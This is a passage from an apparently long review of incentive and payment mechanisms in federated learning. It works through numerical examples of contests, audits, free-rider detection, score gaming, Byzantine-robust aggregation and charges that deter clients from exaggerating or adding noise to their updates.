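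Each client also has limits on how much it computes and how much privacy it loses over all of training. The algorithm keeps a running total of how far the client has exceeded its average allowance and adds it to α or β, so a client that has gone over becomes less willing to work.

For the server, the harm from noise is proportional to 1/(B²ε²). B² and ε² are each proportional to the payment R, so doubling R cuts this harm to a quarter. The server's best payment balances this reduction in harm against the money it spends.

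The experiment simulated 100 clients training on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. The choices settled after 50 to 60 rounds, at about 40 examples and a privacy budget of 20.7. Under the standard definition of differential privacy, a budget that large lets one example change the probability of an observed update by a factor of up to a billion, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The server then paid each client an average of about 760 per round, for work that cost the client at most about 100.

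When the server put a tenth as much weight on money, the total payment rose tenfold, but the gap between the loss and its minimum shrank by only 1.3%. The formulas give a tenfold rise when clients have already reached their limits, and only about a twofold rise when the limits don't matter. Once clients are at their limits, extra money raises the tallies instead of the effort, and a server that takes the tallies as given keeps paying more for the same work.

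The experiment compared the equilibrium choices only with constant and random ones. The equilibrium choices did better than both, but the payoffs came from the same formulas that produced the equilibrium. The comparison therefore checks the mathematics but does not show that this payment rule is better than a simpler one.

### Choosing how much of the model clients train

*How Can Incentives and Cut Layer Selection Influence Data Contribution* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) studies split federated learning, in which each client trains only the first layers of the model and the server trains the rest. The server sets a total reward and decides where to cut the model. A deeper cut gives clients more computing to do, but it may protect their data better, because the output of deeper layers retains less of the original input.

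The energy a client uses per example is proportional to the work in its layers. If clients share the reward in proportion to the data they contribute, this is the same contest as before, with the server controlling how much energy each client uses per example. Doubling the work per example at the same reward halves the total data and leaves each client's share unchanged. But the client must also upload its part of the model, and Lee and colleagues estimate that the size of that part grows exponentially with the depth of the cut. The size of the upload does not depend on how much data the client uses, so a deep cut could drive out clients with small shares.

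In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 60% to 91% depending on the incentive. A server could therefore gain a lot of accuracy by choosing the reward well, provided that clients respond as the model assumes.

### Adding an intermediary

A server may hire data owners through an organisation. Suppose it pays the organisation p per unit of effort, and the organisation pays w per unit to a client whose cost of effort e is e². Backward induction now has three steps. The client supplies w/2, the organisation maximises its profit of (p − w)w/2 by setting w = p/2, and the server chooses p knowing that it will get p/4 units of effort. With the same value of 8e − 2e², the server offers 2.67 per unit and gets 0.67 units. Its payoff is 2.67, the organisation's is 0.89 and the client's is 0.44. The total is 4, compared with 5 when the server hired the client itself, because the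 organisation's margin lowers the client's pay and therefore its effort.

Cao and colleagues study a layered game in which model owners compete for the server's reward and recruit workers to collect their data. The contest formula requires each owner's cost per example, but that cost depends on the pay its workers will accept. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each owner's cost and calculates how much data the owner should supply. It then searches for the budget at which simulated workers collect that amount. The money spent per example becomes the owner's new cost, and the calculation repeats until the results stop changing.

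In a simulation with four owners, this took about ten repetitions. One owner dropped out after the first one because its workers were too expensive. The workers were software agents that learned by trial and error whether to keep collecting data as the budget ran down, their pay shrank and their fatigue built up. With more owners, the server got more data and a higher payoff for little extra money.

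The owners in the algorithm treat their cost per example as fixed when they choose how much data to supply. An owner using backward induction would realise that asking for more data might raise that cost, and would ask for less. Cao and colleagues compared their scheme with a random price and with a fixed price of 10 per example. In another of their tests, the owners started at a cost of 0.2, so beating a fixed price of 10 is weak evidence that the scheme would beat a sensible price.

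### Games without a leader

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) removes the server's payment. Clients gain only from the shared model, and each chooses how many examples to contribute. After every round, each client adjusts its contribution slightly to raise its own payoff, while the server only passes on everyone's contributions and combines the updates. Maleki and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the contributions approach a Nash equilibrium as the model trains.

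In most of their experiments, a client's benefit is a weighted sum of the number of examples each client contributes, and its cost is proportional to the number it contributes itself. Each extra example is therefore worth the same to a client whatever the others do, so the client tends to contribute all its data or none. In one game on MNIST with five clients, three contributed all their data and two contributed none, so training used 46,000 of the 60,000 available examples.

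The server can change this outcome by paying clients to contribute. Suppose each additional example from a client is worth 3 to that client and 5 to the others, and costs the client 4. Without payment, the client contributes nothing, although each example is worth twice its cost to the group as a whole. If the server commits to paying slightly more than 1 per example, the client contributes all its examples. The server needs a source of money for these payments, and to find the right amount it must work out in advance how the client will respond, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game.

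In *DisC* (Choukri, Sabir and Haqiq, 2026), clients also play a game among themselves. They transmit simultaneously so that their radio signals add up in the air. This saves time, but a client with a weak signal can distort the sum. Each client chooses a participation level between 0 and 1. Its payoff rises with a score that increases with useful data and long absence and decreases with distortion, energy use and delay. The payoff falls as total participation moves away from a target. Any change that raises one client's payoff raises a single common function by the same amount, so clients reach an equilibrium by responding in turn. The server then selects the clients with the highest participation levels.

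The server influences the clients' scores, but it makes no choice based on how it expects them to respond. The payoff also probably does not describe a phone owner, who has no obvious reason to care whether exactly ten phones take part. It makes more sense as a rule that a manufacturer could program into its devices.

In a simulation where 10 of 20 clients took part in each round, this method shared participation perfectly evenly. A search method called the grey wolf optimiser was almost as even, with a fairness index of 0.994 instead of 1. The optimiser was also more accurate (97.4% against 96.1%), used about 40% less energy and had a third of the distortion. Choukri and colleagues call their method the most balanced, but the main argument for it is that each client decides for itself.

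### Who played the clients

The tests in these studies differ in who or what made the clients' decisions.

| Study | What decided for the clients | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The equilibrium calculation | Numerical example, no training |
| Javaherian and colleagues | Ten local iterations in the set-up | Training on three image datasets |
| *FEDBUD* | The best-response formulas | Training on CIFAR-10 |
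| Cao and colleagues | Formulas for owners, learning software for workers | Simulated market |
| Maleki and colleagues | A rule for small improvements | Training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Choukri and colleagues | The best-response formula | Simulated wireless network |
| Yashwanth and colleagues | A rule to join if the shared model is better | Training on image and text datasets |

These studies all simulated the payments, and none had people make the decisions. Even in their test on real Raspberry Pi hardware, Luo and colleagues computed the clients' decisions from the game model.

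Training a real model tests the theory's claim that the effort the server wants would produce an accurate model. Learning agents, such as those of Zhan and colleagues, test whether clients can find the equilibrium. But the researchers chose the payoffs that the agents try to maximize. If phone owners or hospitals want something else, the agents will predict their behavior badly even if they learn perfectly.

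Sheremeta found that people overspend in laboratory contests, and organisations in federated projects weigh things that the games' payoffs leave out. Yashwanth and colleagues point to clinical systems that prioritise useful interim results and readiness for deployment, and to a biomedical platform that emphasises governance and compatibility with existing systems. The Swedish hospital pilot stopped over patient privacy, so a higher price per update would not have saved it. Google avoids the question of paying phone users for helping to train its keyboard by keeping the burden on their phones small.

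A direct test of how clients respond to prices would offer randomly chosen prices to real clients and record how much work each one does. In the simplest model, doubling the price doubles the effort. A client with a fixed cost of joining would do nothing until the price passed a threshold, then do a substantial amount of work. The owner of an idle phone might do the same work at any price. These responses require different payment rules, and we cannot learn which response is right from a simulation that assumes one of them.

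## What if a client is paid for work it has not done?

In the models so far, the server pays a client for exactly the amount of work the client chooses to do. In practice the server has trouble knowing that amount. Ali, Ilahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *A systematic review of federated learning incentive mechanisms and associated security challenges* that the server can see neither how much data a client trained on nor how good the data were. A free-rider charges for work it has not done, unlike the client in an earlier example that exaggerated its cost but still did the work.

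### One faker in the contest

In the contest for a reward of 9, the client with a cost of 1 per unit supplied 2 units, the client with a cost of 2 supplied 1 unit, and the client with a cost of 4 stayed out. Suppose the third client now claims effort it has not made. It still has to send an update that looks plausible, so assume each claimed unit costs it 0.1.

The server can't tell claimed effort from real effort, so the contest formulas still apply, with the third client's cost per unit at 0.1 instead of 4. If all three clients took part, the pay per unit would be (1 + 2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55, which is less than the second client's cost, so the second client drops out. The pay for the remaining two is 1.1 per unit, and together they claim 9/1.1 = 8.18 units. The first client's share is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, which is 0.74 units of real work. The faker claims the other 7.44 units and gets about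 nine tenths of the reward.

| | Third client stays out | Third client fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per claimed unit | 3 | 1.1 |
| Real effort | 3 | 0.74 |
| First client's payoff | 4 | 0.07 |
| Second client's payoff | 1 | 0 |
| Third client's payoff | 0 | 7.44 |
| Server's payoff | 7.6 | −2.3 |

A server that foresees this offers no reward. Each unit of money it adds to the reward brings in only 0.083 units of real effort, so a unit of real effort costs it 12.1, and even the first unit is worth only 12. No client trains the model, although the first would have worked for much less. With a second, independent faker, the pay per unit would fall below the first client's cost as well, and the server would pay 9 and get no real effort.

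The damage depends heavily on how much it costs to fake work. If each claimed unit costs the faker c, where c is at most 1, the real effort is 9c/(1 + c)². The server breaks even on its reward of 9 when c is 0.17, and its payoff is 4.2 when c is 0.5. The server can therefore gain a good deal from checks that some free-riders pass, as long as passing them is costly.

### Telling a fake update from a real one

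A free-rider that sends the model back unchanged slows training without pushing the model in the wrong direction. In the averaging example at the start, two clients with 300 and 100 examples moved a parameter from 0.5 to 0.7. If a free-rider claims 400 examples and returns 0.5, the average is 0.6, so the parameter moves half as far in that round.

Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, prove that under simplifying assumptions, a model trained with free-riders converges, on average, to the one the honest clients would have trained alone. The more data the free-riders claim to have, the more slowly it converges. In their experiments with five honest clients, free-riders that claimed half of all the data slowed training slightly. When they claimed 90%, the model's loss was still far from its minimum when training ended, though its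 accuracy was similar.

Free-riders are hard to catch because, as Fraboni and colleagues point out, they want a good model and try to disturb training as little as possible. Most defences are designed to catch attackers who want to change the model, so they look for updates that differ sharply from the rest. A free-rider that sends back an exact copy of the model it received is easy to spot, but it can disguise the copy.

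Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, had already tested how well a server can detect such disguises. They trained a detector that compresses each update into a short description, measures how widely the update's values are spread, and flags updates that don't fit the general pattern. It found a single free-rider among 100 clients, even a carefully disguised one, but when 20 of the 100 were free-riders, no threshold separated them cleanly from the honest clients. All the tests used handwritten digits and a small network.

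Lin and colleagues warn that secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, would hide evidence that a client had skipped its work. The server may therefore have to choose between protecting honest clients' privacy and checking that clients did the work they were paid for.

Both studies assumed that a free-rider never trains. A hospital might instead train honestly at first and stop later, when its budget or priorities change. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that an earlier detector often misses such clients because it adds up each client's record over all rounds, so a few honest rounds hide the later rounds without training. The new detector judges every round separately. The server uses its past models to estimate what a fake submission would look like, then flags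 clients whose submissions resemble it. It also flags clients that differ markedly from the others.

Nakamura tested this method with ten clients, one of which stopped training after two rounds. The detector's average F1 score, which is 1 only if it flags every free-rider and nobody else, was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset and type of fake. In the exception, an honest client's submissions happened to resemble a fake in one of the five runs. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are free-riders. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of clients, so it suits small groups, such as ten hospitals, better than large ones, such as a million phones.

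A client can also do a little work and pass it off as a lot. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) covers a client that copies a tiny dataset many times to appear to hold as much data as the others. A server that paid by number of examples would pay this client in full. The proposed method scores each update without test data and flags outliers. With one such client among five, the method worked well except early in training, when it missed the free-rider more often and sometimes flagged an honest client.

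### Random audits

If the server can't check every claim, it can check some at random and punish the clients it catches. In the one-client example, the server paid 4 per unit, and the client supplied 2 units at a cost of 4, for a payoff of 8 − 4 = 4. Suppose the server now pays for whatever the client claims, up to 2 units. Without the cap, a client could do nothing and claim any number of units.

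The server audits with probability q. A client that it catches loses the whole payment and pays a fine F. A client that claims 2 units and does nothing can expect

8(1 − q) − qF = 8 − q(8 + F)

Honesty pays at least as well if this is no more than 4, which requires

q ≥ 4/(8 + F)

With no fine, the server must audit half the rounds. A fine of 8 reduces this to a quarter. A phone owner is unlikely to pay a fine, but the server can expel a client instead. A client that expects to earn 4 in each of the next eight rounds loses 32 if expelled. This has the same effect as a fine of 32, so the server needs to audit only one round in ten.

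The client must forfeit the whole payment. If the server instead took back only the pay for the missing units and added a fine for each, with the same total penalty for a client that did nothing, the client could do slightly less work than it was paid for. Its last bit of effort costs 4 per unit, so to deter this the expected penalty per missing unit would also have to be 4, and the server would need to audit twice as often.

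The server also has to commit to its audits. If it is sure that the fine has made the client honest, it would rather save the cost of an audit, and a client that expects no audit will cheat. Suppose an audit costs the server 2 and a client caught cheating pays the server a fine of 8. If the server commits to auditing a quarter of the time, the client is honest and the server's payoff is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, where 0.5 is the average cost of auditing. Without that commitment, the only equilibrium has the server still auditing a quarter of the time and the client cheating one time in eight, which is just often enough to make the audits worth their cost. The server's payoff is then 6.

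Audits make mistakes. Let d be the probability that an audit exposes a cheat and f the probability that it wrongly accuses an honest client. To deter cheating, q(d − f)(8 + F) must now be at least 4. At the lowest penalty that achieves this, an honest client that does its 2 units can expect

4 − 4f/(d − f)

This is positive only if audits flag cheating clients more than twice as often as honest ones. A larger fine does not help, because honest clients that are wrongly flagged pay it too.

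Detectors like Nakamura's might be good enough by this standard. With one free-rider among ten clients, an F1 score of 0.9 could mean, for example, that the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags each honest client about 1% of the time. If the server ran the detector every round and withheld payment from flagged clients, cheating would bring in 0.8 and honest work 3.9, so the server would need no fines. But free-riders could learn to evade a detector they face every round, and the tests used fixed types of fake.

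When audits are expensive, the server must also decide whom to audit. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding clients to the audit list one at a time, each time choosing the client whose audit would reduce cheating most. If each additional audit helps less than the one before, this rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

Kim and colleagues also state that there is always a range of penalties strong enough to stop harmful cheating and weak enough to preserve useful cooperation, such as clients sharing calibration data, but their conditions do not guarantee this. Suppose that cheating gains a client 10, cooperating gains it 1, and the audits flag both equally often. An expected penalty of just over 1 ends the cooperation, but cheating continues until the expected penalty reaches 10. The server can then stop the cheating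 without ending the cooperation only if its audits can distinguish the two.

### Paying for quality instead of claims

A server could ignore what clients claim and pay for the quality of what they send. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Stackelberg game on this principle. It measures how unbalanced a client's data are by δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's share of the client's data and its share of a reference dataset. A client that holds only one of ten equally common digits has a δ of 0.9. Clients exert effort by collecting data that reduce δ, at a cost proportional to the reduction.

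The server compares each client k with another client j chosen at random and pays client k

f( Q / (Φδ_k² + Φδ_j² + Υ) )

Here f is an increasing function, Q is an amount the server sets, and Φ and Υ are constants. The denominator comes from an upper bound on how much the two clients' models can differ in their loss on the server's test data. More balanced data lower the bound and raise the pay. Pang and colleagues state that free-riding cannot be an equilibrium of this game.

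The paper's experimental settings can be used to test that claim. In them, f is the natural logarithm, effort runs from 0 to 1, and δ is exp(−effort), which falls from 1 to 0.37 as effort rises. This example uses the paper's lowest values for the constants, Φ = 300 and Υ = 200, and assumes that Q is 2,400 and that lowering δ costs 0.8 per unit.

If no other client makes any effort, a client that does nothing receives ln(2,400/800) = 1.10. Full effort would raise its pay to 1.49 but cost 0.51, leaving 0.98, and any smaller effort also costs more than it brings in. It is therefore an equilibrium for every client to do nothing and collect 1.10. In a better equilibrium, every client makes about 95% of the maximum effort and gains 1.62, but the payment rule doesn't determine which of the two occurs.

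Pang and colleagues' argument against free-riding assumes that the equilibrium is unique, but their theorem proves only that one exists. The theorem also requires that a client's payoff never fall when its own effort rises, which would exclude this example. But under that condition every client could make the maximum effort without lowering its payoff, so there would be no incentive problem to solve.

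Because ln(Q/x) = ln Q − ln x, raising Q adds the same amount to every client's pay, whatever the client does. This can persuade a client to join, but not to work harder once it has joined.

The server must also find out δ without seeing the data. If clients report it themselves, they can lie. The server could instead measure the difference in loss between two clients' models and pay more when the difference is small. But two free-riders that both return the model they received would then show no difference and earn the highest pay.

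The server could pay clients for improving the model's performance on its own test data, so a client that returned the model unchanged would earn nothing. But Lin and colleagues expect better disguised fakes to pass this test, because a convincing fake resembles the other clients' recent work.

*FACT or Fiction* (2024) addresses clients that free-ride by lying about their costs. The server randomly sorts the reported costs into groups of three and holds a competition within each group, designed so that a client cannot reduce its loss by reporting a false cost. The competition is similar to the auction in which a client's bid did not affect its own pay. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, clients did best when they reported their true costs. But even if the server knows a client's true cost, it still does not know whether the client did the training.

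### One client under several names

Expelling a free-rider works only if it can't come back under another name. A client with several names may also be paid several times for the same work, depending on the payment rule.

In the contest, a client gains nothing by using extra names, whether its effort is real or fake. If the faker in the earlier example posed as two clients, the first client would still supply its 0.74 units. Two independent fakers would make the outcome worse, because they would compete with each other and so claim more.

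A flat reward is much easier to exploit. Suppose the server pays 10 for every update it accepts, and training costs a client 2. A client with one name earns 10 − 2 = 8. If it trains once and submits the result under five names, it earns 50 − 2 = 48. The smart contract described earlier rejects exact duplicates, but a client would get around that by changing each copy slightly.

Any rule that pays less for each additional unit has a milder form of the same weakness. *FEDBUD* gives each client a share based on the logarithm of its number of examples times its privacy budget. The clients' choices settled at about 40 examples and a budget of 20.7, which gives a logarithm of 6.7. If a client split its examples between two names, each name would have a logarithm of 6.0, and the client would receive nearly 80% more money for the same data. Under Pang and colleagues' rule, a client would receive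 another lump sum for each additional name.

The server could demand a deposit for each name a client registers and keep it if an audit finds a copied update. With a flat reward of 10 and a deposit of D, submitting an extra copy is unprofitable if the server audits with a probability of at least 10/(10 + D). With a deposit of 90, the server needs to audit only one update in ten, but an honest client must put up 90 to make a profit of 8. Hospitals in a joint project know one another and rarely need this protection. The problem is greatest among anonymous devices, whose owners are also the least likely to pay a deposit.

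### Working only on what the server measures

A client can also train diligently on whatever the server tests and neglect the rest. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kim and colleagues call the clients' behaviour gaming and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes. They had 30 clients, and the server published scores for only five classes. In one run, 30% of the clients trained only on those five.

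| Accuracy | All clients honest | 30% of clients gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Published classes | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Hidden classes | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| All classes | 87.7% | 88.8% |

A server that looked only at the published score would think the model had improved by ten points, even though its accuracy on the hidden classes had fallen by 3.6 points. Overall accuracy rose slightly, so this gaming is harmful only if the hidden classes matter more than the published ones. That might be true of a hospital project that published its scores for common diseases but cared most about rare ones.

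Broader tests reduce the harm from gaming. In a related experiment, gaming lowered accuracy on the hidden classes by 5.2 points when those classes did not count towards the score, and by 2.9 points when they made up 60% of it.

Kim and colleagues also built a simplified simulation, in which the clients' combined benefit fell from 0.95 to 0.33 when 30% of them gamed the score. They say the visible indicators still looked healthy, but the score fell from 0.95 to 0.36, which any server would notice. Making penalties five times as strong raised the benefit only from 0.32 to 0.34. Giving less weight to the published part of the score brought the score closer to the true benefit, but the benefit fell slightly, from 0.34 to 0.31. The sizes of these effects depend on payoffs that Kim and colleagues chose, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the training runs.

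### When honest clients leave

In the contest, the client that faked its work drove out one honest client directly. If clients take part because they want the model, one departure can also lead to another, as happened in Yashwanth and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose a shared model is worth 1 to each of five hospitals for every hospital that trains it. Taking part costs them 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. If all five train, the model is worth 5 to each, so they all gain. Now suppose the hospital with a cost of 3 stops training but keeps sending updates. The model is then worth only 4, so the hospital with a cost of 4.5 loses money and leaves. That lowers the value to 3, so the hospital with a cost of 3.5 leaves next, and the other two follow in turn.

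The free-rider gets 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the model before the project collapses, or 10 in total. It would have gained 2 per round by training honestly, so free-riding is worthwhile only if it expects the project to last fewer than five rounds even if it trains honestly.

Kim and colleagues call such a chain a domino exit. In their model, a client joins the next round if its expected gain exceeds a private threshold, and the gain depends on how many clients took part in the last round. This can create a tipping point, below which participation falls to a much lower level instead of recovering from small losses.

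There is a proof that no tipping point exists if a drop in participation in one round always causes a smaller drop in the next. A server can move towards this condition by making rewards less sensitive to short-term changes, for example by publishing scores less often. The condition guarantees only that participation settles at a single level, which may be low or even zero.

Kim and colleagues also propose that the server watch for falling and erratic participation and switch automatically to stricter audits before the tipping point. In the example, the first departure already begins the collapse, so the server would have to act at once. It could stop the collapse without catching the free-rider by paying the hospital with a cost of 4.5 slightly more than 0.5 per round. That hospital would then stay, the model would remain worth 4, and the other three honest hospitals would have no reason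 to leave.

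## Can payments deter a client that gains from corrupting the model?

A free-rider usually wants a good model as well as its reward, so the server only has to make fake work unprofitable. Other clients gain when the model gets worse or changes in their favour. They may poison the model by sending updates, or training on data, meant to have that effect. A payment deters poisoning only if it outweighs what the client gains from it. The server can also limit the damage by changing how it combines the updates, so a smaller payment may be enough.

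### How one client can control the average

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one parameter of the model. Four honest clients propose 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.3. The fifth wants the average of all five to be −1, so it sends −6.2.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single client can force any result from any weighted average that gives it some weight. The client subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the result it wants and divides by its own weight. It must know what the others send to hit an exact target, but it can ruin the model without knowing this by sending a huge update.

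Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a formula that a few extreme values cannot change much. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two such rules, which treat each parameter separately. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way.) The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 0.2, and so is the trimmed mean after the server discards −6.2 and 0.6.

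Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, picks one client's whole update. The server chooses f, the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand. It scores each of the n updates by adding up the squared distances from that update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score. With five clients and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The update of 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, those of 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.05, 0.6 scores 0.25, and −6.2 scores about 81, so Krum also returns 0.2.

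Krum ignores distant updates because colluding clients could exploit a rule that counted them. If the server chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, one malicious client could send an extreme value that moves the average far from the honest updates, and a partner could send that average. The server would always choose the partner's update, because the average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them.

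A robust rule greatly reduces a malicious client's influence but does not eliminate it. The median stays between 0.2 and 0.3 whatever the fifth client sends.

### What robust rules assume

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that unless most clients are honest, no rule can keep its error within any fixed multiple of the spread of the honest updates. Even with an honest majority, some error is unavoidable. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and the server receives eight updates of 0 and two of 1. If the malicious clients sent the 1s, the honest clients all agree and the right answer is 0. If they sent two of the 0s, the honest average is 2/8 = 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer and be wrong in at least one.

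With f malicious clients out of n, the squared error can be at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. This factor is 1/3 with two malicious clients out of ten and 2 with four. Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant of Krum averages several of the updates with the best scores, and practitioners already preferred it to Krum because it worked better in tests.

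Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires more than an honest majority. If f clients are malicious, there must be more than 2f + 2 clients in total, and the honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. They must also be close to that gradient. With ten clients, two of them malicious, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best version, but the random error from small batches does not, so the condition eventually fails unless clients use larger batches.

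Yin and colleagues also assume that all the data come from one distribution. They show that, for strongly convex losses, the error of any method is at least roughly proportional to α + 1/√m, where α is the malicious share of the m clients and each client holds a fixed number of examples. With 100 clients, this sum is 0.1 if all are honest and 0.2 if ten are malicious. With 10,000 clients, it falls to 0.01 if all are honest, but only to 0.11 if a tenth are malicious.

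In federated learning, honest clients' data usually differ. In the example, the client that proposed 0.6 might be a hospital with unusual patients, and all three rules returned 0.2 when the honest average was 0.3. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) and similar work bound such differences with two numbers, G and B. The honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of that mean. According to *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026), earlier research established that learning can break down once the malicious share of clients reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is a half if B is 0, a third if B is 1 and a sixth if B is 2. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves that the error due to G remains however long training continues.

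### Why a client would corrupt the model

A robust aggregation rule uses only the clients' updates, so it treats a hospital with unusual data the same as a saboteur. But to design a payment, the server has to consider what the client wants. A client may want the shared model to fit its own data better than other clients' data. A company may want its competitors to receive a worse model than its own. A saboteur wants the model to fail and may have no use for it.

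*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) describes how clients would pursue the two goals that still require a decent model. A client that wants a better fit scales up its gradients, and a client that wants to harm rivals adds noise to them. Since both clients use the model themselves, they want to do only limited harm, and moderate payments might be enough to stop them.

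### Charging clients that exaggerate

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which four clients choose a single parameter x. Their losses are x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. If all are honest, training settles at x = 1.25, which minimises the average loss. The first client would prefer x = 0. If it triples every gradient it sends, training settles at x = 0.9375.

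To prevent this, the server charges each client in every round

C × (squared length of its gradient − average squared length of the others' gradients)

The payments sum to zero, so the server neither gains nor loses money. The table also shows what each client would pay in a round at x = 1.25 if all clients were honest.

| Client | Loss if all are honest | Loss if client 1 triples its gradients | Payment if all are honest |
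|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.88 | −1.33C |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 | −9.33C |
| 3 | 3.69 | 5.39 | 17.33C |
| 4 | 3.56 | 3.19 | −6.67C |

The exaggeration helps clients 2 and 4 as well, but it hurts client 3 so much that the average loss rises from 2.47 to 2.62. If client 1 triples its gradient under the payment rule, it pays 48.67C in that round instead of receiving 1.33C.

Chakarov and colleagues prove that, with a suitable payment scale C, a client's best response when the other clients are honest is to send nearly honest updates, and it loses very little by being completely honest. The required C shrinks as the number of clients grows, because each client then has less influence on the model. But C is inversely proportional to the exaggeration the server tolerates, so halving that tolerance doubles every payment.

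The guarantee holds for smooth, strongly convex losses and for clients that expect everyone else to be honest. If all clients exaggerate, they may all end up worse off. Chakarov and colleagues calculate that when many clients each want to estimate their own average, every client has a larger error at equilibrium than if all were honest.

The table also shows that honest clients can lose money. Client 3 pays 17.33C every round because its data favor a very different model from the one that suits the others. It could receive 2.92C by sending a gradient of zero. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes clients may enlarge their gradients or add noise but never shrink them. A free-rider that sent zeros would be paid every round.

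In Chakarov and colleagues' experiments, three clients trained models to recognise handwriting, judge the sentiment of tweets and predict the next character in Shakespeare. One client multiplied its gradients by a constant. On handwriting and Shakespeare, the client benefited from this without charges, but not when C was large enough. On tweets, it had little to gain even without charges. The charges also worked when the server used the median instead of the average, which reduced the gain from exaggerating even without charges.

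### Charging clients that weaken their rivals

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies competitors that pool their data to estimate an average. A client's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own squared error, where λ measures how much the client cares about its own accuracy.

A client can harm its rivals without harming itself by adding random noise to its report, because it knows the noise and can subtract its effect from the result. With five clients, noise with a variance of 100 raises each rival's expected squared error by 100/5² = 4. Rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but as long as the noise is finite, their best response still gives the shared estimate some weight. Each client then gains by adding more noise, so the game has no equilibrium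 with finite noise.

If clients limit their noise to avoid suspicion, they can still benefit from pooling. Suppose ten competitors have the same error variance and each adds noise of that variance. Dorner and colleagues' formula gives each of them 18% of the error it would have alone, compared with 10% if all were honest.

The remedy is again a charge that sums to zero. Each client pays C times the squared distance between its report and the average report, and receives an equal share of what every other client pays. Adding noise with variance α² raises a client's own charge by C(N − 1)²α²/N². It also shifts the average, so the others pay slightly more, and the client gets back Cα²/N² of that. Its gain from the rivals' larger error is α²/N². The noise therefore does not pay if

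C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1)

C must exceed 1/15 with five clients and 1/80 with ten. No value of C works with two clients, because both are always equally far from their average.

If everyone is honest, the expected charge is zero. A client then does better by joining than by working alone if λ is more than N/(N − 1)², which is about 0.31 for five clients. This also improves on robust aggregation, because the error keeps falling as honest competitors join. But the charge works only if clients value accuracy and money on a common scale.

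Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that honest clients may pay or receive large sums by chance. If five honest clients report 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the one that reports 0.6 pays 84% of all the money that changes hands. Expected charges are zero only because the model assumes that no client knows in advance whether its data are unusual. A hospital that knows its patients differ from those at other hospitals would expect to pay and might not join, although its data could be the most useful. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme for firms, not individuals, with C as low as possible.

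They also do not prove that the scheme withstands collusion. If three of five clients shift their reports by s, the average moves by 0.6s, leaving the colluders 0.4s from it and the honest clients 0.6s from it. On average, each honest client pays 0.15Cs², and this money goes to the colluders, who each receive 0.10Cs².

A version without money gives a less accurate estimate to clients whose reports look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found a mistake in its guarantee while using a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A client that ignores the server's estimate loses nothing when the server makes it less accurate, so it can add unlimited noise. The guarantee now requires every client to give the shared estimate some weight, a condition that a saboteur with no use for the model would not meet.

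For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that a large enough C keeps the noise as small as the server wishes, if clients fix their noise levels in advance. They tested the payments on handwriting from 3,597 people, with a third of the writers adding noise. The heaviest noise they compared raised the model's loss by 0.042, and a C of 0.00005 made it unprofitable. Even with a C four times as large, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 in total, in the same units as the loss. On tweets, the harm from noise was 0.079 and the charges were larger, with a tenth of honest clients paying more than 0.034 at the highest C. Using the median instead of the average reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but attackers could do the same harm by adding more, so the charges were still useful.

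### Paying only for updates that pass a test

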